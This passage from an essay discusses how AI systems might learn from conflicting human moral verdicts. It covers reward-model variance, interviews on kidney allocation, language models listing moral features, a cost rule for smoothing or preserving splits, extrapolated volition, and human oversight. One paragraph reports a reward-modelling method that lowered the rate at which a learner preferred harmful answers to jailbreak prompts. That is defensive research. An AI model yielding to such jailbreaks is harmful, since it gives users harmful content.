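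The researchers summarise a whole data set with this measure:

*r*² = *variance of the means* / (*variance of the means* + *average of σ*²)

A value near 1 means the recorded inputs explain nearly all the variation in scores. A low value suggests much of the variation comes from something else. The researchers tested the measure on the chatbot data in which some people had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A second version of the method replaces the bell curve with probabilities for a fixed list of scores.

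| Training data | *r*², bell curve | *r*², list of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave a lower value when the data mixed two standards, even though nobody had told the learner there were two. But a value of 0.53 meant mixed standards in one version and a single standard in the other. So a developer can't rely on a fixed cut-off and should instead compare parts of the data using the same version.

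The method also needs more than one pair of options. With only "sacrifice the one" and "do nothing", a small difference in means with a small spread predicts the same choices as a large difference with a large spread. The learner can begin to tell these two cases apart only when it has data on choices between each option and several others.

Designers can use the spread to make a system cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by a score near the bottom of each one's range, which penalises responses that look good by one standard and terrible by another. With the list version, this ranking cut the share of jailbreak prompts for which the learner preferred the harmful answer from 32% to 13%, compared with 25% for an ordinary scoring model. The learner's accuracy in judging helpfulness stayed at 66%.

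This kind of caution would not preserve the trolley split. If the learner can't detect the push, "sacrifice the one" has a wide spread in both cases, so a cautious learner would probably do nothing in both. The researchers also recommend examining the options with the widest spreads, which would be more useful here. Someone who sorted the sacrifice cases by hand might find that most of the disapproval came from the pushes, or that it came from people who had just read another dilemma, since either could produce a wide spread.

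### Ask people for their reasons

Even a learner that predicts verdicts well may not capture people's reasons for them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she wants to avoid the flu. A utility score can record that she values the vaccination, but not that she values it as a means to something else. On this account, an outcome's value to a person is its value in itself plus the value it adds by changing the chances of other things the person cares about. Suppose catching the flu has a value of −10 points for Miriam and the vaccine lowers her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccination is then worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points to her, but it would be worth nothing if she were already immune.

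The reasons for condemning a push matter in the same way. If people condemn it because pushes usually fail, they should mind less when the push is certain to work. If they object to using the man's body, certainty should make little difference. De Font-Reaulx argues that people's values are all connected like this, so a learner can infer values that nobody has shown it. Hardly anyone has demonstrated that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom, but it follows from wanting to stay healthy. Distinctions people cannot state are harder, because nobody can tell the learner the reason for the verdict.

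But people can often say something useful. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. Participants discussed which facts about patients ought to count, then explained their choice in each of three pairs of patients. Two of the pairs came from the earlier research on unstable kidney choices, and participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

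Half the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts before weighing them. One counted only whether a patient had dependents, since the suffering would be "enormous" whether one child or two lost a parent. Someone with this rule might choose a patient with one dependent over a patient with none who would gain five more years of life. She might also choose a patient with one dependent over a patient with two because the first would gain an extra year. A learner that assigns a fixed weight to each dependent would have to value a dependent at more than five years to fit the first choice and at less than one year to fit the second. It would treat the conflict as noise, even though her rule is consistent.

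Participants also valued the same fact for different reasons. Some favored patients who had waited longer because they saw a long wait as a sign of urgency, others because those patients had suffered longer on dialysis, and others because they thought it fair. These participants might agree about most pairs of patients but would disagree about a patient who had waited for years and was in no immediate danger.

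Some reasons depended on facts the profiles left out. Two participants thought dependents should count only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough to suggest that they were. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some said more information might change them. If a person imagines a patient's dependents as small children one week and grown-up children the next, her answer may change for a good reason, but the change would look random to anyone who saw only her choices.

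Asking for reasons can also change the answer. While discussing a feature, four participants changed their minds about whether it mattered. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not count, but then found himself treating them as a sign of quality of life. Keswani and colleagues interpret such changes as learning. That is plausible, though people also abandon judgements because they can't put the reasons into words.

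The interviews covered only three choices per person, so they can't show how well the stated reasons would predict later choices. The researchers also acknowledge that they could not check for considerations people used without mentioning them. It is therefore best to treat a stated reason as a suggestion. If someone says that only young dependents count, the developer can add dependents' ages to the profiles and see whether her choices change as she predicted.

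### Let a language model suggest features

Language models can suggest missing features, and using them costs much less than interviewing people. Binz and colleagues used one to propose revisions to theories that predicted people's choices poorly. A developer could likewise show a model two cases that people judge differently, ask for every difference that might matter, and then, for each difference, write a pair of cases that differ only in that respect. But the model would have to keep track of the morally relevant details in a long, messy description.

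Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested whether models can identify the morally relevant features of a case. They used GPT-5.4 to write 1,000 short moral cases and asked eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list those features for each. They then added distractions, such as an emotional story before the case, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated chat history.

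The distractions often changed how many features a model listed. To compare the lists' meanings, the researchers used another model that gives similar numbers to passages with similar meanings. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity between each model's lists with and without distractions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, fell to about the level of unrelated cases under several distractions, so the measure can detect a failure.

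The score might still miss the loss of the one feature that explains the split, because it takes the best match for each feature and then averages over the list. Suppose a model lists ten features, and nine have matches of 0.87 in the other list. The tenth, that the plan needs the victim's body, explains the split but is missing from the other list, so its best match is only 0.60. The average falls from 0.87 to 0.843, which still looks very stable. Kilov and colleagues accept that their measure may be too coarse to register some moral changes, and that a model could be perfectly stable by giving the same generic list every time.

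Their test also relies on the researchers to decide which details are irrelevant. That is easy when the detail is an unrelated chat. It would be much harder for personal force, because people disagree about whether it is relevant. So a language model is a promising source of candidate features, but if it leaves a feature off its list, that is weak evidence that the feature doesn't matter.

### Smooth, preserve or ask

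Once a developer has a candidate feature, they still have to decide what the learner should do with it. They may never be certain, so the decision should depend on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the split tracks a relevant difference. Smoothing is a mistake if it does, and preserving is a mistake if it doesn't, so the expected losses are

*smoothing* = *p* × *cost of erasing a relevant difference*

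*preserving* = (1 − *p*) × *cost of keeping an error*

The learner should preserve the split when the expected loss from erasing it is larger than the expected loss from keeping it. Suppose erasing a relevant difference carries a loss of 4 and keeping an error carries a loss of 1. If *p* is the probability that the split reflects a relevant difference, the learner should preserve it when 4*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.2. The developer can therefore have good reason to preserve a split that is probably a mistake.

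The third option is to ask people before deciding. If asking always gives the right answer, it is worthwhile whenever the loss from asking is less than either of the other two losses. The table uses an assumed loss of 0.3 for asking.

| *p* | Loss from smoothing | Loss from preserving | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.95 | Smooth |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Ask |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | Ask |
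| 0.90 | 3.60 | 0.10 | Preserve |

With these costs, the learner should ask when *p* is between 0.075 and 0.7 if people always answer correctly. If they are right only 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct, asking is worth at least 0.3 only when *p* is between about 0.15 and 0.31. When *p* is 0.5 or more, asking is worth nothing, because even an answer of "this difference doesn't matter" would leave *p* at 0.2 or higher, where preserving is still at least as good as smoothing. Asking is most useful when the learner is close to undecided between the two, because the answer could then determine which it chooses.

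Asking people "Do these cases differ morally?" is a poor way to find a distinction they can't state, because many who can't think of a difference will say no. The learner would find out more by asking for a verdict on a new pair of cases that differ only in the suspected feature. This would help show whether the feature affects people's judgments, but to find out whether it deserves weight, the developer would also need to ask people to consider the arguments.

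Deciding how bad each error is also requires moral judgement. Treating the erasure of a relevant difference as four times as bad as keeping an error might suit the footbridge, if treating pushing like turning could lead a machine to kill someone it ought to have left alone. That ratio would be a bad choice for the Moral Machine pattern in which people denied a large pedestrian the benefit of the doubt that they gave an athlete, because preserving the pattern could lead a machine to kill people for their size. If keeping the error is instead four times as bad as erasing a relevant difference, the learner should preserve the pattern only when *p* is above 0.8. The people whom a preserved prejudice would harm may also be missing from the group that supplied the verdicts, so a developer who asks only that group is likely to underestimate the harm.

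It is better to apply the rule to each feature than to the split as a whole. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that personal force matters morally and a 60% chance that using a victim as a means does. If ignoring a feature that matters is four times as bad as keeping one that doesn't, and the learner cannot ask, it should ignore the force and keep the objection to using the victim. It would then treat a trapdoor like a push, but still distinguish both from turning the trolley. If the features matter only in combination, the developer should give the combination its own probability.

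### What people would want if they knew more

The rule assumes there is a right answer for *p* to be about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed one way to define that answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggested that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these extrapolated wishes only where they converge. On this view, *p* is roughly the probability that people would still judge the two cases differently under those conditions.

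This approach gives sensible answers when a verdict depends on a false belief. Someone who rejects the push only because she thinks it will fail would presumably accept it if she knew it would work. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help a person smoke if he wants to only because he thinks smoking is harmless. Yudkowsky's proposal points towards what the smoker would want if he knew the risks.

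Extrapolating people's wishes is less helpful when the result depends on how they reflect. If people who start from the switch case come to accept pushing, and people who start from the footbridge case come to reject turning the trolley, their wishes may never converge. An AI that acts only on convergence would then leave the trolley alone, which is what one of the two sides wanted. People might also converge on a shared mistake, as Kamm feared when she heard that different cultures agree about the trolley. More time and knowledge could help people find the principle behind an unstated distinction, but might also lead them to argue themselves out of a good one. Nobody can run the extrapolation to find out, and interviews in which 4 out of 20 people change their minds are a very limited substitute.

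Developers meanwhile have to give their models some guidance. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its AI model Claude, and the company uses it in training. Such guidance can affect many split verdicts at once. A general instruction to trust intuitions that nobody can justify would protect prejudices as well as unstated distinctions. An instruction to act only on principles one can state would remove some prejudices, but it would also stop most people who rely on the difference between a means and a side effect from using it, because they cannot state it.

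When Anthropic published the constitution, it explained that Claude should, for now, generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight over its other ethical aims, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Oversight makes both kinds of mistake less harmful if people can notice them and correct the model. If it halved the harm from each in the example, the threshold for preserving would stay at 0.2, but the learner would have less reason to ask first and would do so only when *p* was between 0.15 and 0.4. Asking less often makes sense for advice that someone can reconsider, but not for pushing a man off a bridge, because correcting the model afterwards would not help him.
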